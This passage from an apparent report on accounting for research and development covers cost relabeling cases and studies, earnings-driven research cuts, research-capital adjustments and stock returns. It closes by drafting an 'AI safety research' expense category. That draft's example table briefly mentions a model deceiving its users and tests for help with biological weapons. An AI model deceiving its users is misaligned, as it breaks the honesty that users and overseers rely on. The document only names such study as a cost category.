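| Research actually done | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

Relabeling production costs as research leaves profit at $10 million but raises the gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, from 40 to 43 percent. It may also raise the share price, because investors tend to value research more highly than other expenses. A company that doesn't report its research spending makes it harder for competitors to learn the amount. If a company expenses its research, cutting that spending raises profit immediately.

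The last column is the most misleading. Shen (2013) points out in *Over-Reporting of R&D by Classification Shifting within Core Earnings* that managers can cut research spending and hide the cut by relabeling other costs as research. A reader would see steady research spending and lower administrative costs, and might conclude that the managers had become more efficient.

### An advertising company's research line

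L90, an internet advertising company later renamed MaxWorldwide, ran its campaigns on a system called adMonitor. The system was fully operational in 1999, but L90 recorded about $26 million of adMonitor's costs in 2000 and 2001 as research and development. According to the SEC's order in *MaxWorldwide, Inc., f.k.a. L90, Inc* (2003), the company had spent the vast majority of this money on running the system, fixing its faults and adding capacity.

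The company corrected its accounts, and MaxWorldwide's *Form 10-K* (2003) shows where the costs went:

| New category, $ million | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Product development | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| General and administrative | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total formerly called research | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The product development costs for 2001 were the pay of staff who enhanced existing products. Another company might reasonably have called that work research if the improvements were significant. But product development was only 11 percent of the total in 2000 and 18 percent in 2001, and the rest is hard to defend as research.

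The reclassification did not change L90's net income, but it greatly reduced gross margin. The SEC calculated that moving all of the supposed research into cost of revenue would have raised that cost by 38 percent in 2000 and 106 percent in 2001. This implies that L90 originally reported a cost of revenue of about $13.3 million for 2001, against revenue of $27.6 million. Moving just the $10.4 million would have lowered its gross margin from about 52 percent to 14 percent, before the company's other corrections.

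L90's previous auditor had gone out of business, so the company hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to audit the old accounts again. Chief Marketer's *MaxWorldwide Stock Delisted* quotes the finance chief as saying that the company discovered the misclassified research while working with the new auditor.

The SEC ordered L90 to stop violating the rules on reporting, record-keeping and internal controls, and L90 accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also brought fraud charges against four former officers, but those charges concerned fake advertising revenue (*John C. Bohan, et al*, 2003). The SEC clearly treated the relabeling as a violation, though it was already pursuing the company for something worse.

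### Looking for relabeling from outside

Researchers can't inspect most companies' ledgers, so they estimate how much research expense a company would normally report and look for an unexplained excess. Mohanram, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Does Financial Information Presentation Format Matter?*, use a fairly simple model:

research ÷ assets = a + b₁ × (1 ÷ assets) + b₂ × (last year's research ÷ assets) + b₃ × cash + b₄ × q + unexplained research

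"Assets" means the company's total assets this year, and "cash" is its average cash during the year divided by those assets. The ratio q, a rough measure of growth prospects, is the market value of the company's shares plus its liabilities, divided by its assets. The researchers estimate a and the four b coefficients separately for each industry, so they compare each company with similar ones.

Suppose a company has $100 million of assets and reported $5 million of research last year. Its cash is 20 percent of assets and its q is 2. Suppose also that a is 0.002 and the other coefficients are 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.002, all invented for this example. The model then predicts research of 5.4 percent of assets, or $5.4 million. If the company reports $7 million, the model leaves $1.6 million unexplained.

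The company may have relabeled $1.6 million of other costs, or it may have hired a team to develop a new product. The model can't distinguish between them. It is also bad at detecting relabeling when the amount is the same every year. If the company relabeled $1 million both last year and this year, last year's inflated figure raises the prediction by $900,000, so only $100,000 of this year's relabeling looks unusual.

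Researchers therefore look for other signs that a company has relabeled costs as research. Relabeling takes a cost out of another expense line, so an unexplained excess in research should coincide with an unexplained shortfall in that line. The relabeled spending also produces no inventions, so the company should later have fewer patents than its reported research would suggest.

Shen looked for the shortfall in other operating expenses at US companies from 1975 to 2011 whose research expense exceeded 0.5 percent of sales. The model predicts the change in research expense from factors including sales, profit, cash flow and capital spending. Among otherwise similar companies, a $100 fall in other operating expenses was associated with an extra $1.10 of research expense that the model did not explain, and among larger companies with an extra $6.40. Both associations are small but statistically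 significant.

A company with a fixed total budget would show the same pattern without relabeling anything, because spending more on research would leave less for everything else. Shen tested this by repeating the analysis for selling and administrative costs and for production costs. Those rose and fell with the company's other expenses, which they shouldn't do under a fixed budget. The extra research expense also tended to reverse the following year. The link between higher research expense and lower other expenses was stronger when a manager aged 63 or over was about to retire, when earnings missed analysts' forecasts by at least a cent, and in the fourth quarter.

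These results are good evidence against a fixed budget, but they don't rule out a real change in what employees do. A company that moves ten engineers from customer support to a new product lowers one expense line and raises the other by the same amount. If it moves them back a year later, both changes reverse.

Shen's model may also miss some relabeling. It uses profit before research as a predictor, and relabeling raises that profit by the amount relabeled. If more profitable companies normally do more research, the model will count part of the relabeled cost as expected research spending.

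### Production costs and the gross margin

A company that is about to miss its profit forecast can still try to protect its gross margin. *Do Firms Specifically Manage Gross Margin Ratio?* cites evidence that this margin matters more to a company's market value than other components of earnings do, especially when earnings fall short of forecasts.

Poonawala and Nagar (2019), in *Gross profit manipulation through classification shifting*, found that managers on average recorded some production costs as operating expenses to just meet the previous period's gross margin. The managers moved costs into both research expense and selling and administrative expense, but were more likely to choose research. That makes sense if investors regard research as an investment and administration as a burden.

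*The impact of R&D classification shifting in high-technology industries* (Qiao, 2024) covers companies in these industries from 1988 to 2012. Those that recorded production costs as research expense were more likely to meet or beat gross margin benchmarks. They later had lower research productivity, share returns and operating performance. Qiao used five methods to check that the pattern reflected relabeling rather than wasteful research. In a Berkeley dissertation with the same title, Qiao also found that the relabeled part of research expense produced no innovative output, as one would expect if the money had never paid for research.

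Shen, by contrast, found that unexplained research expense was clearly linked to lower selling and administrative costs but only weakly to lower production costs. Shen argued that auditors would be harder to persuade about production costs. The studies may be compatible, because moving production costs is most useful to companies close to a margin target, and Shen averaged over all companies. L90 at least shows that an auditor could accept a large transfer from production.

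Some companies barely meet last year's margin because they controlled their costs well. An unusually large number of companies barely meeting it suggests that some of them manipulated their figures, but doesn't show which ones.

### When China moved research onto the income statement

Until 2018, Chinese listed companies included research expense in general and administrative expenses and gave the amount in the notes. In June of that year, the Ministry of Finance required them to show it on a separate line of the income statement, which neither US GAAP nor IFRS requires. The rule made the figure much easier to see but gave investors no new information.

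Mohanram and colleagues compared the three years before the change with the three years from 2018, using 15,618 annual observations of nonfinancial companies that reported some research. The averages, as a percentage of total assets, were:

| | 2015–2017 | 2018–2020 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research expense, all companies | 1.86 | 2.24 | 20% |
| Other selling, general and administrative costs | 3.20 | 3.47 | 8% |
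| Research expense, state-owned companies | 1.52 | 1.62 | 6% |
| Research expense, other companies | 2.01 | 2.49 | 24% |

State-owned companies are a useful comparison because the government doesn't judge their managers by the share price. Their reported research spending hardly rose, so a general boom in Chinese research is a less likely explanation for the increase at other companies.

By a rough calculation, relabeled costs might account for about 6 percent of reported research. Research and the other administrative costs together rose from 5.06 to 5.71 percent of assets. If research had grown at the same rate as this total, it would have reached 2.10 percent of assets, but the reported figure was 0.14 percentage points higher. The difference could be relabeled costs, or companies could have expanded research faster than administration.

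The simple averages are easier to trust than the paper's main regression, which gives a larger increase in research, 0.68 percent of assets. The regression also includes a separate effect for each year, which overlaps with the comparison of the two periods and makes the estimate hard to interpret.

The researchers also found that after the change, companies filed fewer patent applications for a given amount of reported research spending. This is consistent with relabeling, but other factors could also explain it. The government had begun to emphasize the quality of patents over their number, and some new projects may not have had time to produce any. Mohanram and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have started real but inefficient projects, but they think this is less likely because capitalized research spending did not rise.

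Their most direct evidence comes from the 2017 research expense, which companies published in that year's notes and again in their 2018 accounts for comparison. Companies whose industry peers reported a lot of research tended to revise the 2017 figure upward by more. New projects can't explain a change in the previous year's figure, but a more careful count could, since accountants preparing a prominent new line may have found research they had previously missed.

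### Relabeling to reach a tax threshold

China's tax rules also gave companies a reason to relabel other spending as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines a large tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a set share of sales. That share varied with company size (Chen and colleagues, 2017).

Suppose a company's tax rate falls from 25 to 15 percent if it spends at least 3 percent of its sales on research. The company has sales of 100 million yuan, taxable profit of 10 million and research spending of 2.6 million. It can reach the threshold by relabeling 400,000 yuan of administrative costs as research, which saves it 1 million yuan in tax without any additional research.

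A threshold also helps researchers, because they know where the incentive begins. If companies relabel administrative costs to qualify, those costs should be unusually low just above the threshold. Using tax records, Chen and colleagues estimated that relabeling accounted for 24.2 percent of all reported research. In an earlier version, the 2019 revision of their working paper, they attributed 30 percent of the increase in reported research, rather than of the total, to relabeling.

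The 24.2 percent estimate depends on a model of how companies weigh the tax saving against the costs of research and relabeling. It is also a poor guide to how much American companies relabel, because it comes from a program with an unusually large reward for reaching a single threshold. The US research credit has no such threshold, though the IRS shortcut gives large companies some reason to relabel.

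Relabeling can also lead governments to underestimate how much research raises productivity. If a quarter of reported research spending is really administration, dividing the productivity gains by the reported figure understates the return on the real research. After allowing for relabeling, Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling research would raise a company's productivity by 9 percent.

### Companies with patents but no research figure

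Many companies don't report a figure for research spending, and people who use the data often treat the blank as zero. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, checked these companies against patent records and found that 10.5 percent had applied for and received patents, 14 times the share among companies that reported zero research spending.

The companies that had patents but reported no research figure had patent filings similar to those of all but the top 5 to 10 percent of companies that did report research.

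A company may innocently leave the figure blank because its research is too small to be material, or because its production engineers invented something while doing their ordinary jobs. But Koh and Reeb also found that these companies became more likely to report research after outside events forced them to change auditors. A new auditor doesn't make a company more inventive, so at least some of the blanks probably reflected earlier accounting judgments. Some companies may also have wanted to keep their spending from competitors, a motive that Shen acknowledges but doesn't test.

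The patent test misses failed research and inventions that companies keep secret, so the other 89.5 percent may include companies that do research too.

Leaving out companies that don't report research spending can distort studies of innovation. Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Innovation Around the World*, note that studies limited to companies that report research spending and have US patents exclude more than 90 percent of the companies in Compustat, a standard database of company accounts. Using records from 30 patent offices, they found that the missing figures follow predictable patterns across companies and countries, so the companies left in such studies are not a random sample.

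*Deleting Unreported Innovation* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) tested six ways of handling missing data. Excluding companies without patents was especially bad, because it led researchers to find effects that didn't exist. Replacing blanks with zeros and marking those companies with a separate variable could also bias the results. The paper recommends multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, repeats the analysis with each and combines the results.

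### Cutting research to reach a profit target

A manager who cuts the research budget to meet a profit target breaks no accounting rule. The reported figure is correct, but lower than it would have been without the target.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more about how they manage earnings. Seventy-eight percent admitted to sacrificing long-term value to make earnings smoother. Most said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' consensus forecast for the quarter. The executives preferred such decisions to adjusting the accounts within the rules.

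That preference may partly reflect what executives are willing to admit. The survey took place in late 2003, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. A year earlier, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had increased the penalties for manipulating accounts, while postponing a project remained legal.

Company accounts provide a better test, but a company that cuts research may have run out of money rather than be trying to reach a target. Researchers can partly separate the two motives by calculating profit before research. Suppose three companies each spent $10 million on research last year. This year, before research, the first loses $2 million, the second earns $7 million and the third earns $15 million. Only the second company can turn a loss into a profit by cutting research. If it wants to avoid a loss, it should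 be the most likely of the three to cut.

In 1998 the accounting professor Brian Bushee used this kind of comparison to study how shareholders influence American companies. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin, 2023) summarizes his finding that managers were less likely to cut research to raise earnings when institutions such as pension funds owned a large share of the company. They were more likely to do so when the institutions were "transient" owners, who trade in and out of shares.

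Oswald and colleagues applied the same method to Britain's switch to IFRS. They compared 134 companies that had to start capitalizing development costs with 141 that continued to expense everything, using up to six years of data on each side of the change. The table shows how often companies cut research spending when a cut could bring them up to a target:

| | Before IFRS | Under IFRS |
|---|---|---|
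| Avoiding a loss: companies that had to start capitalizing | 61% | 33% |
| Avoiding a loss: companies that went on expensing | 53% | 46% |
| Meeting analysts' forecasts: companies that had to start capitalizing | 63% | 40% |
| Meeting analysts' forecasts: companies that went on expensing | 50% | 62% |

Both declines among the capitalizing companies are statistically significant, while neither change among the others is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Capitalizing makes a cut less useful. If a company capitalizes 40 percent of its research spending and amortizes it from the following year, an even cut of $1 million adds only $600,000 to this year's profit. (It could still cut only the work that it expenses, and then the whole $1 million would count.)

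When trying to avoid a loss, companies that had to capitalize still reduced their research *expense* almost as often as before, in 56 percent of cases compared with 61 percent. They did this by capitalizing a larger share of their spending, which made the reported expense a worse guide to their research. Shareholders probably still benefited, because the research continued and Oswald and colleagues found that these companies also invested more efficiently.

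The data also suggest that a shortage of money didn't fully explain research cuts before IFRS. Among companies that later had to capitalize, 61 percent of those that could avoid a loss cut research, compared with 48 percent of those that faced a loss whatever they did. But the difference is only weakly significant, and companies that went on expensing showed no significant difference.

Few British companies chose to capitalize research when they could, even if doing so might have helped them protect it. Oswald and colleagues say capitalizing looked like a sign of weakness because most companies that did it were poor performers that needed the higher profit. Motohashi and colleagues found a similar concern in Japan before 2000, where companies with patents expensed all their research immediately to look financially strong to lenders. A company can therefore choose its accounting method to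 appear cautious as well as profitable.

Evidence is mixed on whether chief executives hold down research spending before they retire. An American study from 1991 found that research grew more slowly in an executive's last years, but a 2004 study of a later period found no such cuts. Its author suggested that boards had begun to reward research in executives' pay. Shen found that around retirement research expense stayed normal while other operating expenses fell. Another possible explanation, then, is that some executives cut research and relabeled other costs as research to hide the cut.

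Companies about to sell shares to the public can gain from reporting higher profit or from making their research look more impressive. Oswald and colleagues cite a study in which companies whose managers sold more of their own shares in an initial public offering tended to hold down research spending. Mohanram and colleagues cite another that found unusually high research expense at such times. Which temptation is stronger may depend on what buyers of the shares want. In *The Impact of R&D Information "Window Dressing" on the Long-term Value*, Zuo and Shen (2026) examine companies that listed from 2019 to 2021 on China's STAR Market, a stock market for technology companies. They argue that the market's emphasis on research ability may lead some companies to exaggerate theirs.

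### How much of it is honest judgment?

Reported research rose much more at Chinese companies whose managers cared about the share price, and Shen found stronger signs of relabeling when earnings missed forecasts. Accountants can honestly disagree about borderline costs, but that doesn't easily explain either result. Honest disagreement would lead some companies to report too much and others too little, with no particular connection to what their managers stood to gain.

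Model error is a more serious objection, because incentives often coincide with real changes in a business. A company may miss its forecast because its main product is failing, and respond by moving engineers to work on a replacement. Its research spending would rise and its other costs fall, as they would under relabeling. Shen also found a weaker version of the pattern among companies with *less* research spending than the model predicted, and accepted that some other mechanism might be involved.

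The studies still make it likely that some companies relabel, because the Chinese tax threshold, the revised 2017 figures and the poor results of relabeled research would each need a different innocent explanation. But the evidence is about groups of companies, so an investor who finds an unexplained excess at one company should first check whether it has started a new project. The studies also don't give a reliable estimate of how much American companies relabel. Shen's $1.10 and $6.40 describe how costs move together and can't be converted into a share of reported research.

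### Enforcement since L90

The SEC has punished misleading classification in other parts of the accounts. In 2023 it charged DXC Technology, an IT services company, with misclassifying tens of millions of dollars of expenses, which DXC left out of an adjusted profit figure published alongside its official one. The expenses included relocation costs that DXC attributed to a merger but would have had to pay anyway, according to Cooley PubCo (2023). DXC paid an $8 million penalty, according to GRC Report's *SEC Charges DXC Technology with Misleading Non-GAAP Disclosures*.

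DXC's classification raised a profit figure that the company presented to investors. Relabeling a cost as research does not change total profit, so the SEC may find it harder to show that the error was material. Materiality is easy to show when a correction cuts a company's gross margin from 52 to 14 percent, but most relabeling presumably has a much smaller effect.

On August 5, 2026, the SEC announced a new enforcement unit for financial reporting and accounting. Skadden's *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit* (2026) explains that the unit brings together specialists from separate offices across the country. They may be better able to pursue relabeling, but they will still need evidence of what employees actually did.

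## What investors and analysts learn from R and D figures

Analysts mostly take a company's reported research expense as given and compare it with the company's size. Suppose a hearing-aid maker spends $100 million on research and has sales of $1 billion and a market value of $1.5 billion. Its research intensity is 10 percent measured against sales and 6.7 percent measured against market value.

Dividing R and D spending by sales shows how much of its resources a company puts into research. Dividing it by market value shows how much research an investor gets for each dollar paid for the shares. If the share price halves, the first ratio stays at 10 percent and the second doubles to 13.3 percent, although the company's research has not changed.

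Whether a company's ratio of R and D to sales is high depends on its industry. *The Stock Market Valuation of Research and Development Expenditures* (Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis, 2001) found that US companies doing research spent 3.75 percent of their sales on it in 1995, up from 1.7 percent in 1975. Software companies spent almost 17 percent, drug companies 12 percent and makers of transportation equipment less than 4 percent.

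### Building research capital

One year's expense doesn't show what earlier research has left the company with. An analyst can estimate this by undoing the 1974 rule on a spreadsheet. Research capital is the sum of past years' research spending, with each year's amount reduced by the share that the analyst assumes the company has used up. Chan and colleagues assume that spending loses a fifth of its original value each year:

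research capital = this year's spending + 0.8 × last year's + 0.6 × the year before's + 0.4 × the year before that + 0.2 × the year before that

Suppose the hearing-aid maker started doing research five years ago. In millions of dollars, its position at the end of year 5 is:

| Year | Research spending | Share left | Research capital | Charge in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20% | 5 | 5 |
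| 2 | 50 | 40% | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 75 | 60% | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 350 | | 250 | 50 |

For an older company, the analyst would need a sixth year of figures, because the last fifth of that year's spending is also charged to year 5.

The analyst adjusts the profit by adding back the $100 million the company expensed and subtracting the $50 million charge. The company has no debt, so all of its capital is shareholders' equity.

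| | As reported | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after tax, $ million | 100 | 150 |
| Capital, $ million | 250 | 500 |
| Return on capital | 40% | 30% |
| Market value divided by profit | 15 | 10 |
| Market value divided by capital | 6 | 3 |

After the adjustment, the shares look much cheaper, and the business looks less profitable for the capital it uses. Profit rises by the full $50 million because the adjustment doesn't change the company's tax bill. *Research and Development Expense* (Damodaran, 1999) recommends this approach for valuation, treating research as capital spending that the company can still deduct for tax.

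As with any capitalized cost, the profit adjustment disappears once spending levels off. But if the company keeps spending $100 million a year, its research capital settles at $300 million. With the same reported profit and capital, its return on capital then falls from 40 to 18 percent. Expensing can therefore make a mature research company appear to use capital much more efficiently than it does.

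The five-year life is an assumption, and it affects profit more than return on capital. The hearing-aid maker's adjusted profit in year 5 would be $125 million with a three-year life and $175 million with a ten-year life. Its return on capital would only move between 28 and 32 percent, because a longer life raises both profit and capital.

Chan and colleagues based their rate on a 1996 study by Baruch Lev and Theodore Sougiannis, which estimated how much past research still contributed to earnings in different industries. They thought five years might be too long for software and too short for drugs. Five years would probably be far too long for an AI training run, though the methods the company learned might outlast the model.

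Even with a rough schedule, the adjustment can change how expensive an industry looks. These are the figures for 1995:

| Industry | Price to earnings, reported | Price to earnings, adjusted | Price to book value, reported | Price to book value, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 51.8 | 23.4 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Drugs | 27.2 | 20.9 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Computers and office equipment | 22.4 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
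| Transportation equipment | 16.7 | 13.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Analysts calculate research capital from what a company spent, whether or not its projects succeeded. A company whose projects all failed over the last five years has the same research capital as a rival that spent the same amounts and succeeded every time. This matters less for a whole industry than for a single company, because failures and successes partly average out across an industry.

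### Do investors use the figures?

FASB had argued that expensing and disclosing research costs would help investors judge a company's risk and return. Sinning (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Information Content of Statement of Financial Accounting Standards*, tested the claim about risk. The dissertation estimated beta, a measure of how strongly shares move with the market, for companies that had to stop capitalizing research and compared it with beta for companies that had always expensed and disclosed it. Shares with a beta of 1.5 tend to rise by 1.5 percent when the market rises by 1 percent.

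The first group's beta fell sharply around the time FASB published its draft rule, but the other group's beta fell too, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Sinning concluded that the rule had given investors no new information. They might have learned enough from the old accounts, or have found out about research spending elsewhere. But they could also have changed their profit forecasts without changing their view of the risk, which this test wouldn't have detected.

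*Capitalization versus Expensing* (Kothari, Laguerre and Leone, 2000) reviews later research on whether share prices reflect research capital. Lev and Sougiannis recalculated accounts as if companies had capitalized their research, and found that the adjusted figures matched share prices and returns more closely than the reported ones did. They saw this as evidence against FASB's reasons for expensing.

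It is also evidence that investors were already treating research as an investment, since companies hadn't published the adjusted figures. Anyone could calculate them from past accounts, so publishing them might not have told investors much. The British results from Ryu and Zarowin are a better test of whether capitalizing adds information, because managers there had to judge which projects qualified instead of applying a formula.

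### Research and later returns

If share prices already reflect the value of research, investors shouldn't be able to earn more just by buying research-heavy companies. Chan and colleagues tested this by sorting US-listed companies every April from 1975 to 1995 and following their shares for three years. Companies that reported research returned an average of 19.65 percent a year, and those that didn't returned 19.50 percent. Among the companies that reported research, those that spent the most relative to sales did no better than the rest.

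Sorting the companies by research spending relative to market value gave a very different result. The table shows average annual returns in percent. The last column compares each company with others of similar size and ratio of book value to market value.

| Research relative to market value | Five years before sorting | Three years after | Three years after, compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
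| Lowest fifth | 29.2 | 15.1 | −1.7 |
| Middle fifth | 21.0 | 19.1 | +1.1 |
| Highest fifth | 9.9 | 26.2 | +6.1 |
| No reported research | 20.3 | 19.5 | +0.3 |

The companies in the highest fifth had mostly disappointed shareholders but were still spending 11 percent of sales on research. Chan and colleagues think investors had become too pessimistic and had missed a sign of managers' confidence. A manager under pressure to raise profit can easily cut research, and these managers hadn't. Over the next five years, this group's earnings grew by 17 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for companies that reported no research.

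The effect depended on past performance. Among the companies with the highest research spending relative to sales, the half with the weaker returns over the previous three years went on to beat comparable companies by 4.4 percent a year, while the stronger half beat them by only 0.1 percent. The comparison companies had similar past returns, so the 4.4 percent is more than the usual rebound of shares that have fallen a long way.

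But the same pattern appears with advertising. Shares of the fifth of companies that spent the most on advertising relative to their market value also outperformed those of similar companies, by 3.1 percent a year. Dividing any kind of spending by market value tends to pick out companies with cheap shares, which may be cheap because investors have made a mistake or because they see a real danger.

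In *An Examination of Long-Term Abnormal Stock Returns and Operating Performance*, Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique (2004) studied 8,313 cases between 1951 and 2001 in which a company unexpectedly increased its research and development spending by a significant amount. The companies' stock returns and operating performance were unusually good afterward. The researchers conclude that investors were slow to recognize the value of the increases. Managers may raise research spending because they know a project is going well, so the extra spending didn't necessarily cause all of the later success, but it could still have been a useful signal to readers of the accounts.

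Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2012), in *Misvaluing Innovation*, tried to distinguish companies that were good at research from companies that just spent a lot on it. For each company they estimated:

sales growth this year = a + b × (research ÷ sales, some years earlier)

One measure of a company's research track record uses eight years of data to estimate b, the relationship between its research spending and its later sales growth. There are five estimates, for research done one, two, three, four and five years earlier, and their average is the track record. A high average means that the company's sales tended to grow faster after years of heavy research.

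Among companies with high research spending, shares in those with the best track records outperformed shares in those with poor ones by more than 11 percent a year between 1980 and 2009. That figure is adjusted for differences in market risk, company size, valuation and recent share performance. The companies with good records also went on to produce more patents and new products. A test on British, Japanese and German companies gave similar results.

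An investor might have had trouble earning that 11 percent. The portfolio of heavy spenders with good records held an average of only ten companies. A reviewer for CFA Institute (2013) suggested that investors might be ignoring such companies because their shares rarely trade, in which case the strategy would not work in practice. Cohen and colleagues point out that the ten companies made up 0.71 percent of the market's value, a larger share than that of a portfolio of small, cheap companies that researchers have studied for decades.

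The track record is also less stable than it first appears. Seventy percent of companies in the top fifth were still there a year later, but each new estimate reuses seven of the previous eight years of data. When the researchers replaced the real figures with random numbers, 54 percent still stayed in the top fifth. The 16-point difference is better evidence of lasting skill than the full 70 percent.

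### Undervalued or risky?

A high average return can mean that a share was too cheap, or that investors wanted compensation for its risk. Suppose a share costs $100 and investors expect it to be worth $112 in a year. If equally risky shares return 12 percent, $100 is a fair price. If they return 8 percent, the share should cost $103.70, and investors have undervalued it. The researcher sees only the 12 percent return and has to work out what a fair return would have been.

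The results of research are hard to predict. Kothari and colleagues used more than 50,000 annual observations of US companies from 1972 to 1992 to measure how much each company's earnings varied over the following five years. An extra dollar of research was associated with about three times as much variation as an extra dollar of capital spending. The difference remained when they added later research expense and depreciation back to earnings, so it doesn't just reflect companies expensing research and depreciating capital spending. This supports FASB's 1974 argument about uncertainty better than the studies the board cited at the time.

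The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers also controlled for the volatility of each company's share price. They think this adjustment may go too far. Share prices are volatile partly because research is uncertain, so controlling for volatility removes some of the effect they were trying to measure.

Chan and colleagues also found that share prices were more volatile at research-heavy companies. For the fifth of companies that spent the most on research relative to sales, the standard deviation of monthly returns was about 2.2 percentage points higher than for similar companies that did no research. The average standard deviation for companies doing research was about 13 percent. They suggest that more detailed disclosure might reduce this volatility, but they don't show how much of it comes from poor disclosure and how much from the research itself.

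In standard theory, investors earn a higher return only for taking risks that affect many companies at once, because they can't avoid those by spreading their money. Volatility alone doesn't justify a higher return, because an investor who owns shares in a hundred research companies can offset one company's failed project with another's success.

Evidence from 1975 to 1995 suggests that investors undervalued the companies with the most research spending relative to market value. In months when the market did worse than Treasury bills, it trailed the bills by an average of 3.25 percent, while these companies trailed them by 2.60 percent. In good months, these companies beat the market. But twenty years of data may not include the kind of disaster investors feared, and Chan and colleagues accept that they may have missed a source of risk.

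More recently, Franceschini (2025), in *The Innovation Long-Run Risk Component*, finds that shocks to total research and development have lasting effects on the economy and are a significant risk for investors. The risk explanation depends on a risk like this, which investors can't avoid by owning many companies. It also requires research-heavy companies with cheap shares to be more exposed to that risk than other companies, which a result about the whole economy doesn't establish.

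Goyal and Wahal (2023), in *R&D, Expected Profitability, and Expected Returns*, offer a simpler explanation. Because 51 percent of companies reported no research, they read filings for signs of unreported work, such as laboratories, patents and research tax credits, and estimated the missing amounts from each company's size and industry. They then repeated the tests with data from 1975 to 2021.

Goyal and Wahal first found the familiar pattern, with the companies that had the most research spending relative to market value earning 2.74 percent a year more than a standard five-factor model predicted. Profitability is one of the five factors, and these companies were highly profitable, but their shares moved as if they were unprofitable. This happened because the model's measure of profit included accruals, which are amounts that companies record before or after the cash changes hands. When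 Goyal and Wahal measured profitability in cash instead, the unexplained return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Replacing research spending with research capital made no difference, so they concluded that explaining returns didn't require capitalizing research.

This result weakens the claim that investors overlook research in particular, but it doesn't prove that they price it correctly. Investors may undervalue all companies with high cash profits, and research-heavy companies may just be common among them. Goyal and Wahal also argue that the track-record study and other studies of mispricing left out expected profitability.

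Investors don't seem to undervalue research in general, because the stocks of companies that did research returned almost the same as the stocks of those that didn't. They may well have undervalued struggling companies that kept up their research. Whether they misjudged these companies' research or their cash profits is still unclear.

### A mistake in the database

Many of these studies take their research figures from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Paff (2006), in *In-Process R&D (IPRD) Write-off Misclassifications In Compustat*, checked its data for 57 companies from 1994 to 1999. In about 12 percent of the observations, the company's annual report showed a write-off of unfinished research acquired from another company. In 38 percent of those cases, Compustat had added the write-off to research expense.

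The error affected less than 5 percent of observations, but it can be serious. Suppose the hearing-aid maker bought a competitor in year 3 and wrote off $100 million of unfinished research. With this error, the database would show $175 million of research for that year instead of $75 million. A researcher would think that the company had more than tripled its research and then cut it by over 40 percent, when its own spending had risen in both years. Research capital at the end of year 5 would be $310 million instead of $250 million. An analyst might reasonably count the purchase as capital, but it wasn't an increase in the company's own research.

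Paff also found that the Compustat figures gave larger estimates in a statistical model, which suggests earlier studies may have overstated how much the research tax credit encourages research. The problem should be smaller in data from 2009 onward, when companies stopped immediately writing off the unfinished research of businesses they bought.

### What analysts use besides the total

Even an accurate total doesn't show what the research was for, how good it was, how close it is to producing something or whether it worked. Drug companies are the clearest example, because they usually publish a pipeline, a list of their drugs in development and the stage each has reached. Two companies could report the same $100 million a year even if one spent it all on a single drug in its final trials, with a 60 percent chance of approval, and the other divided it among five drugs in early trials, each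 with a 10 percent chance.

If an approved drug is worth $1 billion, the expected value is $600 million for the first company and $500 million for the second. The real gap is wider because the second company will also have to wait longer and pay for more trials. If its five trials are independent, the second company has a 59 percent chance of ending up with nothing, compared with 40 percent for the first. Although the two companies report identical research expense, an analyst can estimate these differences from their pipelines, using uncertain probabilities and values.

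Most other industries don't have such clear stages, so analysts may look at patents instead. LeCompte summarizes a study by David Hirshleifer, Po-Hsuan Hsu and Dongmei Li in *The Efficient Innovation Premium*. The study divided companies' patents by their research spending. Between 1981 and 2006, buying shares in the companies with the most patents per dollar and betting against those with the fewest earned 0.28 to 0.42 percent a month, after adjusting for company size.

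Patents give some evidence of what research produces, but companies keep some inventions secret, and one patent can be worth far more than another. The number of patents per research dollar also depends on a spending figure that managers can alter. A company that reports half of its research as administrative costs appears to produce twice as many patents per dollar, while relabeling other costs as research makes a company look less productive than it is.

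Managers can tell investors what the research money was for. Cohen and colleagues found that investors made smaller mistakes about companies with good track records when those companies gave more guidance about future earnings. The researchers assume that companies that give more guidance also tell investors more about other things, including research. But managers choose most of what they disclose. FASB's new expense tables will show only what companies bought with their research budgets.

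Later profits are harder to misrepresent than a project description, but they can take years to arrive. Goyal and Wahal found that R&D relative to market value helps predict cash profits up to ten years ahead. An analyst judging a company's 2026 research by its profits might therefore have to wait until 2036.

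## How an AI safety research expense could be defined

ASC 730 defines research and development and requires US companies to disclose its cost, so analysts can start from a published total. No accounting standard defines AI safety research. A company that wanted to report the cost of this work would have to decide what counts as safety research, which costs to include, how to divide costs shared with other work, and what period the figure covers.

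### A draft of the category

AI safety research could be defined as planned investigation or development whose main aim is to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm, to understand why, or to make the harm less likely. As in ASC 730, work with this aim counts even if it fails. The words "serious harm" exclude work on most ordinary faults, such as fixing a chatbot that gets a shop's opening hours wrong.

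ASC 730 relies on lists of examples to make its definition usable, and a safety category would need them too:

| Counts as safety research | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Studying why a model deceives its users | Fixing a fault that a customer reported |
| Developing a new way to examine a model's internal calculations | Using the same tools to make a model run faster |
| Designing a test for help with biological weapons, and running it before release | Repeating an established test on a model already on sale |
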